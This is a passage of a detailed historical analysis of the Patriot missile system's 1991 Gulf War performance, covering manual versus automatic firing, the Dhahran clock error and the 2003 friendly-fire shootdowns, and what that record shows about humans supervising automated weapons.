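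There were also reasons to prefer a low count, especially of launches with no real target. Those launches were clear malfunctions of an automatic weapon, and the Army and Raytheon were seeking money and customers for later versions. Raytheon also took part in the official evaluation. According to the House committee, the Army had paid the company $520,000 for its analysis by April 1992, and between three and nine Raytheon employees usually supported the work. Sullivan and colleagues concluded that the organisations that buy and build a weapon have too much at stake to judge it impartially.

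These interests do not show that anyone altered a number. The Army official who admitted to 24 launches at false targets was probably not trying to play the problem down, since the only other known count is lower, at 22. The debris count is more open to influence because it required judgement and both sides could use it.

### Cost and supply

Each interceptor cost between $600,000 and $1 million, so the 158 launches cost roughly $95 million to $158 million. The 71 fired at debris and empty sky account for $43 million to $71 million of that. For comparison, developing Patriot's missile defence through PAC-1 and PAC-2 cost under $150 million in total, according to the PAC-2 history in Lucas and Rhoades.

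The 158 launches used about a third of the 480 PAC-2 interceptors available in January, and the wasted shots used about 15 per cent. The PAC-2 history lists only 424 as shipped to the Gulf by that month, which would raise the share launched to 37 per cent. The 480 may include missiles that were still on their way or held elsewhere. These shares are upper limits, since some of the 158 may have been older PAC-1 missiles.

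The project office worried that 424 interceptors might not be enough, because intelligence reports suggested that Iraq had a great many Scuds. Factories were making warheads, fuses and guidance sections faster than the plant in Orlando, Florida, could assemble them into missiles. The office therefore began converting older missiles to PAC-2 standard and opened additional assembly lines at an Army depot and in Germany.

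In the end, the overall supply of interceptors was ample. If batteries had fired an average of 3.6 interceptors at each of the 88 Scuds that reached the Gulf states and Israel, they would have used 317. Hildreth does not mention a shortage of interceptors among the reasons batteries did not fire at some Scuds.

An individual city could still have run low. With an equal share of the January stock, the six batteries in Israel would have had about 100 PAC-2s in total, and the 27 launches on 25 January would have used more than a quarter of them in one night. Three more such nights would have emptied nearly every launcher unless new missiles arrived. According to Sullivan and colleagues, the Israelis studied Patriot's performance during the war partly to stop it wasting interceptors on harmless debris.

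## The wartime change from automatic to manual firing

Crews could reduce a battery's waste of interceptors without new equipment by switching from automatic to manual firing, so that they decided whether to fire instead of the computer. Many did so in late January 1991, first in Saudi Arabia and then in Israel. Manual firing probably kept some interceptors from being launched at debris. It contributed less to ending launches at false tracks, and it did not help at Dhahran on 25 February, when a battery failed to track a real Scud.

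### When the batteries changed

The Department of Defense review mentions the change in one sentence and does not date it. Its sources for the change are Simon's 1996 paper and an Army executive summary of 24 January 1991 titled "Patriot TBM Engagement Modes" (TBM stands for tactical ballistic missile). The endnote gives only the summary's title and date, so it is unclear whether the summary ordered the change, reported it or only compared the options. Simon's paper cannot be used to date the change, because its one sentence on manual firing paraphrases what Pedatzur told Congress about Israel.

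*The Patriot Air Defense System* is more useful for Saudi Arabia. It draws on an Army historian's mid-1991 interviews with officers including Colonel Joseph Garrett, who commanded the 11th Air Defense Artillery Brigade. The paper places the change to manual firing after the attacks on Riyadh during the night of 21 January, when Scuds that broke up filled the screens with extra tracks. The Army produced a new software version, and "many" batteries began to fire manually. Some evidently did not, but no published list shows which.

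The batteries in Israel switched to manual firing later. They were still in automatic mode on 25 January, when they launched 27 interceptors at seven Scuds, and Pedatzur says that night prompted the switch. Major General Avihu Ben-Nun, the commander of the Israeli air force, decided how the batteries operated. That probably included the ones with American crews, although the accounts disagree about who had operational control of whom.

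| Date in January 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| Night of 21–22 | Attacks on Riyadh, followed by new software and manual firing in many batteries |
| 23 | Last recorded false targets in the Gulf theatre |
| 24 | Date of the Army's summary on engagement modes |
| 25 | Batteries in Israel, still in automatic mode, launch 27 interceptors |
| After 25 | Batteries in Israel change to manual firing |

Whatever the summary of 24 January said, it did not put every Patriot battery on manual firing at once.

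### What "manual" meant

In manual firing, according to the Army's history, the computer did its normal work and prompted a crew member, who then launched the interceptors from the control station. Nobody steered an interceptor or calculated a launch by hand. This procedure closely matches the semiautomatic mode in the 1987 manual.

Pedatzur's account differs slightly from the Army's, in which a person decided when to launch. Pedatzur writes that in Israel the operator locked the system onto a Scud, and the computer then chose the launch time and guided the interceptors.

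Both accounts could describe the same setting, and in both the battery fired only at tracks that someone had selected. Under the 1987 manual, an operator's order to engage a target moved it to the top of the queue, so an operator who gave the order early may have chosen the target and left the timing to the computer. The wartime software could also have had a separate setting for ballistic missiles. The title of the Army's summary refers to several "modes" for this one class of target, which is consistent with a separate setting but does not establish it.

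### What a crew did during an attack

Pedatzur also gives the fullest description of a manual engagement. The radar detected a Scud at about 90 kilometres, well before the missile began to break up, and the operator locked the system onto what was then the only track. When the Scud broke up, the computer kept following the original target because the warhead at first stayed close to the missile's path. The computer could no longer select additional targets by itself, so the battery did not fire separate interceptors at the fragments.

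The operator therefore only had to choose the first track, while it was still high and far away, and order no more launches when other tracks appeared behind it. This was much easier than telling a warhead from a fuel tank within a few seconds.

The Israelis arrived at this method by filming their crews. Their experts first put video cameras in the two batteries with Israeli operators, to record the radar screen and the people watching it, and later did the same in the American-crewed batteries. They met every day to review the previous night's engagements. They concluded from the recordings that a proficient operator had time to make a reasoned decision.

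Some crews in Saudi Arabia were less selective, at least for part of the war. In *Scud Buster*, Davis (2021) interviewed Joe DeAntona, who had commanded Bravo Battery at Dhahran. DeAntona recalled that when a Scud broke into two or three pieces, his battery could not tell which was the warhead, so it launched at all of them. The soldiers expected chemical, biological or nuclear warheads and felt they "could not take chances". Firing so many missiles also made reloading difficult, because only one kind of truck in the battery could do it.

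DeAntona does not say which mode the battery was using, so he may be describing the first nights, when firing was automatic. But his reasoning would have applied equally to manual firing. If commanders believed that any piece of debris might carry nerve gas, letting the operator decide would not by itself have stopped him from firing at it. The saving in Israel depended on a rule about which track to engage as well as on manual firing.

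That rule offered no protection against a false track from stray radio signals, which could be the first and only track on the screen. The best clue that such a track was false was still the lack of a satellite warning. To act on that clue, a crew firing manually only had to refrain from pressing a switch, instead of having to stop the computer from firing as in automatic mode.

It is unclear how much weight crews gave to a missing warning. The Army's history says that brigade and battalion headquarters used training and testing teams, checklists and seminars to share what they learned from each attack, but it does not reproduce the checklists.

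### How much delay the operator added

None of the main accounts gives a measured delay, but Pedatzur's figures allow an estimate. He puts detection at 90 kilometres, the first interception at 12 kilometres and the Scud's speed at about 2.1 kilometres per second. Allowing 17 seconds for the interceptor's flight and 5 for the computer to process the track, as in the earlier calculation, leaves

(90 − 12)/2.1 − 17 − 5 ≈ 15 seconds

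These 15 seconds are less than half the 34 seconds in the earlier central case, because the radar detects the Scud later and the Scud is moving faster. An operator who locked onto the target within that time would not have delayed the launch, since launching the interceptor any earlier would not have been useful.

An operator who took longer would have lost height. If the interceptor climbs at speed u towards a Scud falling at speed v, each second of delay lowers the meeting point by

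uv/(u + v) = (1.5 × 2.1)/(1.5 + 2.1) ≈ 0.9 kilometres

Hesitating for five seconds beyond the limit would have lowered the interception altitude from 12 kilometres to between 7 and 8. The second interceptor would have met the Scud even lower, which mattered in Israel after the ban on launches that would lead to low interceptions.

Manual firing also became more practical because crews in the Gulf states faced fewer missiles at a time in February. They never had to fire manually against the kind of mass attack that had made automation attractive.

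### What manual firing achieved in Israel

Simon reports that Pedatzur claimed manual firing "helped somewhat with targeting". In his testimony to Congress, however, Pedatzur said that the change allowed the batteries to conserve interceptors but that the Scud warheads "remained untouched", and that some interceptors missed by hundreds of metres.

The claim about conserving interceptors is plausible, but the publicly available figures do not confirm it. Pedatzur gives no count of launches for the nights after the change, and Zimmerman's average of four interceptors per Scud in Israel combines those nights with the earlier ones.

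Under manual firing, the operator could stop the battery from opening new engagements against debris, but Pedatzur's testimony also shows that the operator had no comparable control over where an interceptor already in flight was aiming. Pedatzur says that the system did not switch to the trailing fragments after the operator had locked on. Yet he also reports brief losses of lock from the data recorders, and these almost certainly happened under manual firing because the recorders arrived so late in the war. The operator could choose the right missile at 90 kilometres, and the radar could still shift to the wrong part of it some 30 seconds later.

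The operator also could not correct the fuse. The Israeli team recommended software changes to make the warhead explode earlier and to cope with the changing speeds of the fragments. On 19 February, video showed a Patriot passing within a few metres of a Scud warhead but exploding too late. By then an operator was choosing the battery's targets and its software had been revised, but neither change could fix the late explosion.

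### What ended the launches at false tracks

Many crews in Saudi Arabia began firing manually at about the time their radars received shrouds and new software. The Department of Defense presumed that the shrouds and software had stopped the launches at false targets, and did not credit the switch to manual firing.

The dates only weakly support crediting the crews with curbing launches at false targets. If they changed over immediately after the attacks on Riyadh, manual firing was already under way when batteries in the north fired at three false targets on 23 January. Those batteries may still have been in automatic mode, or their operators could have ordered the launches themselves, since real Scuds were in the air that night and a satellite warning would have made a false track look genuine. If most crews changed on or after 24 January, the timing fits much better, but it fits the technical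 repairs equally well.

The fact that firing at false targets stopped completely is more informative. By the earlier estimate, batteries had fired at 11 or 12 false targets in six days, or about two a day. At that rate, they would have faced about 70 more in the 36 days from 24 January to the ceasefire. Crews who rejected nine out of ten would still have fired at seven, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone fired at any. Operators are unlikely to have rejected every false track when they looked so much like real ones, and at any battery that stayed in automatic mode, no operator was choosing the targets.

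The logs also suggest that shrouds stopped the false tracks. A shroud could keep out the stray signal, whereas manual firing could prevent a launch but not a detection. The review's count of 20 includes false targets that drew no fire, so its sources recorded at least some detections without launches, and that count also ends on 23 January. If false tracks had kept appearing and crews had declined to fire, a few would probably have been logged.

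Crews may still have prevented some launches before the repairs reached them. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), installing a new software version meant shutting a battery down for at least one to two hours. Batteries guarding the same city could not all install it on the same night without leaving the city undefended. Changing the firing mode, by contrast, required no new parts. But none of the main accounts describes a crew that saw a false track and chose not to fire.

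The argument that the crews reduced unnecessary launches is stronger for debris, because shrouds could not stop the radar from detecting real pieces of metal. Pedatzur describes how choosing one target early kept the computer from engaging the rest. But the Army was also changing the software to help the system pick out real targets, so any fall in launches at debris cannot be attributed to the crews alone.

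Hawley writes that the Army nevertheless left the war favouring automatic mode. This fits with a wartime change to manual firing if commanders saw it as a stopgap. By the end of the war, the Army had corrected the faults behind the false tracks, and in March 1991 it believed that Patriot had stopped nearly every Scud it engaged. It published its later success rates by country, not by firing mode, so officers had no figures suggesting that crews had done better than the computer. The Army could also see the manual engagements as a success for automation, since the computer still tracked the target and guided the interceptors.

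### The clock error at Dhahran

The failure of 25 February was the reverse of the false launches, as a real Scud arrived and Alpha Battery's computer produced no target. The battery, which was protecting the Dhahran air base, had been running for more than 100 hours without a restart.

GAO traced the failure to the way the computer handled time. After the radar first detects an object, the computer predicts where the object will be at the next look and processes only the signals from a small area around that point, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the object's speed and on the time, which Patriot's clock counted in whole tenths of a second. To use that count, the computer had to convert it into seconds, but its registers held only 24 bits, and a tenth has no exact binary form. The conversion therefore lost about a ten-millionth of a second on every tick. As Skeel, in *Roundoff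 Error and the Patriot Missile*, notes, the error grew in proportion to the time on the clock. It came to 0.0275 seconds after 8 hours, which moved the range gate by 55 metres, and 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours. For a Scud travelling at about 2,000 metres per second, the shift after 100 hours was

0.3433 × 2,000 ≈ 687 metres

After roughly 20 hours, the gate had shifted by about 137 metres and the system could no longer track a Scud. By the evening of 25 February, Alpha Battery's gate had shifted five times that far.

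The Patriot project office had learned of the problem from Israeli data two weeks earlier, on 11 February. It released a correction on 16 February but did not work out how long a battery could safely run. On 21 February, it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long that was. Officials assumed that nobody would leave a battery running that long. The corrected software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February, according to The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), an account of internal Army documents. It did not reach Dhahran until the 26th. A restart would have reset the clock to zero in 60 to 90 seconds.

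The evidence for this diagnosis is strong but incomplete. GAO's staff examined the program and confirmed the error in the machine instructions, but no recording shows exactly what Alpha Battery's radar did that evening, and Army investigators said they would never know the cause for certain. *Patriot info* (Orr, 1991), a post to an internet discussion group, summarises a magazine article in which a retired officer from the Patriot project blamed a Scud that was faster than the software allowed for. GAO's explanation is better supported because it rests on the code and the known running time.

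### Why permission to fire did not help

The two explanations agree about what the crew faced. The retired officer said that the crew received warnings of the Scud by voice and data link but could not engage it because the computer displayed no target. Manual firing let an operator accept or refuse a track that the computer displayed, but he still could not fire at a missile that his own radar was not tracking.

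The main accounts do not record which firing mode Alpha Battery was using, but the mode would have made no difference because the computer would have lacked the same track in automatic mode. The failure is therefore not evidence that the batteries should have stayed in automatic mode.

Major Larry Hollars, the battalion commander, could see the danger on a monitor in an underground bunker but could do nothing about it. According to The Seattle Times, he saw the Scud come within about 20 miles of the air base and could tell that Alpha's radar was not tracking it. At 2,000 metres per second, the missile was then about 16 seconds away. An interceptor normally needed 17 seconds just to climb to 12 kilometres, and restarting the computer would have taken at least a minute. Someone could have intervened in time by restarting the system during a quiet period hours or days earlier, but the crew did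 not know that they needed to.

There is no evidence that the crew had a usable track and held their fire, although some later accounts imply that they hesitated. In an article for the thirtieth anniversary, the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance writes that one battery detected the Scud but could not confirm it, and that the operators "had a decision to make" and could not engage an unconfirmed track. The radar may have detected the Scud once, because its first search did not use the range gate, before the computer looked for it in the wrong place. But a single detection did not give the operators a target they could engage. The article also gets other facts wrong, counting the false target of 18 January as a successful interception and placing the evening attack on the barracks in the early morning.

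The House Committee on Government Operations found no fault with the soldiers who operated Patriot during the war.

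## What the 1991 record shows about supervising automated firing

In automatic mode, a Patriot crew had supervisory control, meaning that the computer fired by itself while people monitored it and could intervene. Hawley argues that the Army learned the wrong lesson about this arrangement from the Gulf War and suffered the consequences twelve years later. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. These losses are a good test of his argument because crews were again supervising a largely automatic system that reported missiles where there were none.

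### How success in 1991 bred trust

Hawley writes that the Army came out of the Gulf War "very full of itself", and that its pride turned into complacency, which led it to trust automatic mode more than it should have. The Army then put less experienced soldiers in the crews and cut individual and crew training, which made soldiers less able to catch the computer's mistakes.

Hawley says he foresaw this in 1992, when he was working on a project about automation for the air-defence centre at Fort Bliss and wrote a paper applying the existing research to Patriot. He urged the people who developed the system and its training to be cautious with automatic mode, but didn't persuade them, and moved to other work when the project ended. After the 2003 losses, he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. One of the inquiry's technical specialists told him the paper had "predicted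 everything that happened to Patriot" in the war.

Outsiders cannot check that prediction, because Hawley did not publish the 1992 version. The published version, *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), cites later research and discusses the 2003 losses. It also calls Patriot's performance in 1991 a dramatic demonstration of the value of automation. It describes the system as fully automatic under human monitoring in both wars, although many crews fired manually from late January 1991.

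The warning may also have failed because it never appeared in the documents that Army decision-makers used. In his 2007 retrospective, Hawley reviewed about twenty years of official assessments of how soldiers worked with Patriot. He found no discussion of effective supervisory control or inadequate training, and concluded that his own professional community had missed the two largest problems.

The weakest part of his argument is the claim that success in 1991 caused the cuts in training and experience. He gives no figures for the cuts, and the Army was shrinking after the Cold War anyway. The evidence that crews were poorly prepared by 2003 is much stronger, because several inquiries reached that conclusion.

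### What monitoring demands of people

Hawley and colleagues use the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation. At level 5, which matches Patriot's semiautomatic mode, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level 6, which matches automatic mode, the person has a limited time to veto the action. At level 10, the computer acts alone and ignores the person. Hawley's central claim is that "an automated system in the hands of an inadequately trained crew" is in effect fully automated, because the crew lacks the knowledge to use its veto.

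He gives several reasons why even good crews struggle. One is that it is hard to stay alert when almost nothing happens. Hawley and colleagues cite research showing that even highly motivated people find it hard to watch a mostly uneventful display for more than about half an hour. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss after the 2003 war, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

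An operator who rarely handles an engagement himself also gradually loses the skill. When something unusual happens, he notices it later and takes longer to regain control, because he has to work out what is going on and what the computer is about to do before he can decide whether to intervene.

Automation can increase the training a crew needs, because operators must understand how the computer classifies and selects targets as well as which switches to press. Simulators help, but the rare cases in which human judgement matters most are the hardest to reproduce. Hawley is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this work, and thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

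The first launch at Dhahran in 1991 fits Hawley's points about trust and knowledge of the system much better than his points about vigilance. Three people were watching the displays on the second night of the war, and they noticed the false track immediately, so boredom does not explain the launch. Their difficulty was judging a track that looked right on a system they had no reason to doubt. They had not lost an old skill either, since nobody had ever shot down a ballistic missile in combat.

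### The British Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Patriot sent a coded radio challenge and received no reply. The crew fired and killed both men in the aircraft.

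The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes a series of failures behind the launch:

- Patriot's computer used very broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles, based on types found all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have.
- The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the challenge, had a fault that the crew did not know about, most likely a loss of power.
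- The battery could send an encrypted challenge, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only through a neighbouring battery's radio.

The British board describes the crew as launching the interceptor themselves. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command also concluded that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within the rules, and found no negligence. The Tornado shootdown is therefore poor evidence against automatic launches in particular, but it shows that a crew can decide to fire and still act on the computer's mistake.

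The British board found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but included too little on the weapons Iraq had or on recognising false alarms. If the crew that shot down the Tornado had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The board says the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley says less than ten seconds. The board's figure deserves more weight because its members had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both countries. Hawley mentions his figure only in passing, and he may have meant a shorter part of the engagement. If the board is right, the crew had more time than the central estimate of 34 seconds for a Scud in 1991, and the Tornado case is not evidence for the shortest decision times calculated for that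 war.

### The Navy F/A-18

The practice of keeping launchers on standby, which some units adopted after the Tornado's loss, failed on 2 April.

The fullest public account is in *Blue On Blue*, by the television reporter Riggs (2004). He had travelled with the battalion earlier in the war but had left by then, so he relied on unnamed Army sources. They told him that the track on Echo Battery's screens was more convincing than the false ones the crew had seen before. Several batteries seemed to be tracking the same missile, and the computer showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on Echo Battery. The battalion's control centre also had the track.

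The battalion's tactical director gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare for a shot, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The crew could have pressed a tab on the display to see whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but two interceptors launched before anyone could check. The interceptors destroyed the F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The crew saw that the target had disappeared and celebrated.

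Investigators disagreed about how much blame individuals deserved. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the interceptors in flight. Central Command found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but its public summary did not say how, so we can't tell how serious the violation was. Hawley thinks the reprimand was unfair and that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command's finding and Hawley's view could both be right, since soldiers can break a written procedure while following habits that their training encouraged.

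The origin of the track is also uncertain. In 2007, Hawley wrote that Patriot had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In 2017, he instead described a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. In that account, the interceptor, a PAC-3 with its own radar seeker, searched for a missile that did not exist and found the aircraft. An Army report summarised in the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* also lists interference between electronic signals as a possible factor. If interference caused the track, the fault was much the same as the one that produced false tracks in January 1991. Recordings might have settled the question, but according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

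False missile tracks had appeared before the invasion. A battery in Jordan had experienced them, but the Army did not tell the units in Kuwait that needed to know. Riggs saw false tracks in Kuwait, and was present when a Raytheon employee burst into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers there said they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. The company's trainer could not make the system reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise recognising them.

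Some crews did overrule the system. According to Riggs's sources, Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south, received an order to fire when its screens began to show a second F/A-18 as a missile. Its officers, who had more time than Echo's, examined the flight data and held their fire. The next day, Echo Battery's screens showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The crew had lost contact with the battalion and had authority to fire, but they no longer trusted the system and did nothing.

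If these reports are accurate, Hawley's claim that a poorly trained crew makes a system fully automated is too strong. Crews from the same battalion could refuse to fire when they had time to check or a recent reason for doubt. But Echo's restraint was also risky. If one of the fifteen tracks had been a real missile, the crew would probably not have fired at it.

### What the American inquiries found

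In 2004 Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain how such losses had become almost inevitable. Hawley's team read inquiry documents, interviewed specialists and watched crews train. They traced the problem to the designers, who had automated as much as they could without working out whether people could do the remaining jobs. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers had not fully corrected the problem and trainers had not taught crews about it. Units drilled their crews in routines and often put inexperienced soldiers in the most important positions. The Army's board of inquiry judged Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard.

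The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, similarly found that Patriot had operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. The panel thought this design was necessary for heavy missile attacks but unsuitable for the war the crews were fighting. It also found that the encrypted system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that a battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone".

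Its figures show why trust was so dangerous. In 30 days, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system mistook a proportion e of those sorties for missiles, the share of missile tracks that were real would be

9 / (9 + 41,000e)

If a system mistook one sortie in about 4,600 for a missile, it would report as many false missiles as real ones. At one in 1,000, it would report 41 false missiles, and only 18 per cent of the tracks it classified as missiles would be real. This calculation is simplified, because many sorties never came near a battery and others passed several. But it shows that a system could classify 99.9 per cent of aircraft correctly and be wrong about most of the missiles it reported.

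These inquiries are not fully independent because they drew on many of the same Army investigations. The Army produced separate evidence in 2006, when it tested new Patriot software meant to correct many of the faults revealed by the war. Hawley's team found that the test unit had completed its training events without reaching the required performance standard. During the test, its crews again "shot down" friendly aircraft in circumstances like those of 2003.

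### From empty sky to shared airspace

Patriot batteries fired about 24 interceptors at false tracks in 1991, and a similar error may have killed a pilot in 2003. The Gulf was also full of friendly aircraft in 1991, and squadrons at Dhahran were flying around the clock when the battery there fired at targets that did not exist, so a more crowded sky does not seem to explain the worse outcome in 2003.

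The interceptor may explain part of the difference. The PAC-2s of 1991 relied on the ground radar and destroyed themselves if they met nothing. A PAC-3 can search for a target with its own radar as it approaches the predicted meeting point. This is useful against a real missile but dangerous if the missile does not exist and an aircraft is nearby. A PAC-2 could still have destroyed an aircraft that crossed its path, so the harmless outcome in 1991 was also partly luck.

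A Patriot battery shot down the Tornado because the rules allowed it to engage supposed anti-radiation missiles in self-defence, and a descending aircraft could look like one. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported that no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon test director, told the paper that if Patriot could not distinguish aircraft from missiles, it needed much stricter rules of engagement. On 24 March, the day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar also locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired first and disabled the radar, and nobody was hurt.

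### The case for automatic firing

Hawley and the Defense Science Board both accept that a mass attack may require automatic firing. This is a strong reason to have an automatic mode, but not to leave it on all the time. Nothing in 2003 resembled a mass attack, and the 1991 calculations suggest that a crew facing one or two Scuds usually had time to press a switch.

Patriot's defenders can also cite its success in 2003. The Defense Science Board judged that batteries definitely stopped eight of the nine ballistic missiles they engaged that year and probably stopped the ninth. These missiles were slower than Scuds and did not break up, but stopping them still protected the soldiers below. This result shows that automatic engagement can work well against real missiles, but it does not answer Hawley's objection about what happens when the missile is not real.

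There is no record that the 1991 launches at false tracks killed anyone, and the launches stopped within a week. Both facts matter when weighing automatic firing against the danger from a Scud. But the launches probably stopped because of shrouds and software, so the fact that they stopped is not evidence that people supervised the computer well.

Hawley also mentions reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991. He calls them anecdotal and gives no dates, units or circumstances. The reports are plausible given the later losses, but too vague to count as evidence.

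The most serious practical objection to tighter control is that it can leave crews too little time to fire. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively "took Patriot out of the fight", since a ballistic missile often left too little time to ask. According to the Army's report on the war, crews had only about 90 seconds to detect and engage the shortest-range Iraqi missiles. Iraq fired no more missiles after the restriction was imposed.

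That objection holds against sending every request to a distant headquarters but is much weaker against requiring approval from the battery's crew. The Israeli experts who filmed crews in 1991 found that proficient operators had enough time to decide.

### What each remedy asks of a person

The remedies differ mainly in when a person must act, what he must know, and what happens if he does nothing.

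| Remedy | What a person must do | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each shot | Judge the track and order the launch | The battery does not fire |
| Veto | Spot a bad track and stop the launch in time | The battery fires |
| Launchers on standby | Judge the track before making the launchers ready | The battery does not fire |
| Outside confirmation | Compare the track with evidence from another source | Depends on the rule for unconfirmed tracks |
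| Limits set in advance | Decide beforehand what the computer may fire at | The computer fires within the limits |

Approval and a veto require the same judgement, but if the operator does nothing, a battery that needs approval holds fire and one subject only to a veto launches. Suppose an operator judges tracks perfectly but fails to act on one in ten. With the 19 Scuds and 20 false detections of January 1991, he would allow about two false launches if he had only a veto, and miss about two Scuds if the battery needed his approval. A veto might be better over a city under attack, where wasting a few interceptors could be less harmful than missing a Scud. Approval is safer in airspace with many friendly aircraft and few enemy missiles.

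But operators make mistakes, and their approval does little good if they simply agree with the computer, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did. Approval works best when the operator has good information and a simple choice. The operators in Israel, for example, only had to pick the first track.

Keeping launchers on standby was a poor substitute for approval because the same control both readied the launchers and allowed them to fire, so an order to prepare for a shot could also release one. The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to an engagement. *Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes it as a step back from full automation. The setting would probably have prevented the accidental launch at the F/A-18, although the crew might then have approved a launch.

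Outside confirmation comes from a source other than the operator's own radar. In 1991 the best example was a satellite warning, which a stray signal in a Patriot radar could not produce. Another Patriot battery is a weaker check. Several batteries seemed to confirm the missile that turned out to be White's aircraft, perhaps because the same interference or software had misled them all. Even an independent source can fail, so commanders must decide in advance whether a crew may fire without its confirmation.

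Setting limits in advance leaves people with the least to do during the engagement, and it could have prevented the Tornado's loss. Commanders could have narrowed the criteria for anti-radiation missiles to those Iraq possessed, loaded the missing codes, and kept returning aircraft away from the batteries. People had days or weeks to do this, while the crew had about a minute. This approach depends on somebody foreseeing the problem. In February 1991, officials knew that running Patriot for a long time could affect its tracking, but they did not set a time limit before the Dhahran failure.

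Good limits therefore depend on learning quickly from mistakes. Hawley recommends that crews build trust case by case, through experience, and practise on difficult examples. The Israelis came close to this with their daily reviews in 1991. In 2003 the American batteries in Jordan and Kuwait had similar information about false tracks, but it did not reach everyone in time.

Each remedy still needs trained people. Armed Forces Journal's article describes crews who arrived at an advanced training centre and first needed extensive remedial lessons. Patriot operators take several years to become fully competent, but the Army's personnel system often moved them before then. New controls such as Weapon Safe also changed the crews' procedures, which gave them more to learn.

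### Policy and practice since 2003

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It has a special provision for supervised weapons that defend bases against sudden or very large attacks, a description that fits Patriot in automatic mode.

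Hawley's experience suggests that such wording can make little difference in practice. He writes that air-defence systems had long operated under a similar requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined, and that officials were satisfied with "a warm body at the system's control station". The law he cites covered strategic defences against missiles early in their flight, so it probably did not apply to Patriot. His criticism still applies to the directive if officials count an operator with a veto as exercising judgement without checking whether the operator has the time, information and training to use it.

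In July 2026, Tan wrote that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and argued for updating the Pentagon's definitions (*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, 2026). President Trump had already ordered the armed forces in June to adopt AI faster (Weaver, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to deal with a purchasing system that could not keep up with technology (Oliverio, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). By early December, an internal memo had set deadlines for organising the command (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

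After 2003, the Army changed Patriot's firing controls, added further oversight of engagement decisions, and taught crews how to question the computer's classifications. The Air Force still controlled the authority to fire when Hawley wrote in 2017. He thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that the system could be wrong. But the Army had not substantially lengthened training, and crews in tests still made mistakes like those of 2003 in situations they had not practised.

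American forces have continued to shoot down their own aircraft with weapons other than Patriot. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both aviators ejected safely. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that investigators blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Investigators had found the same combination of poor preparation and unreliable equipment in Patriot units twenty years earlier. *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026) reports that an American aircraft shot down an Air Force F-16 in the Middle East in December 2026 through what the military called "incorrect targeting".
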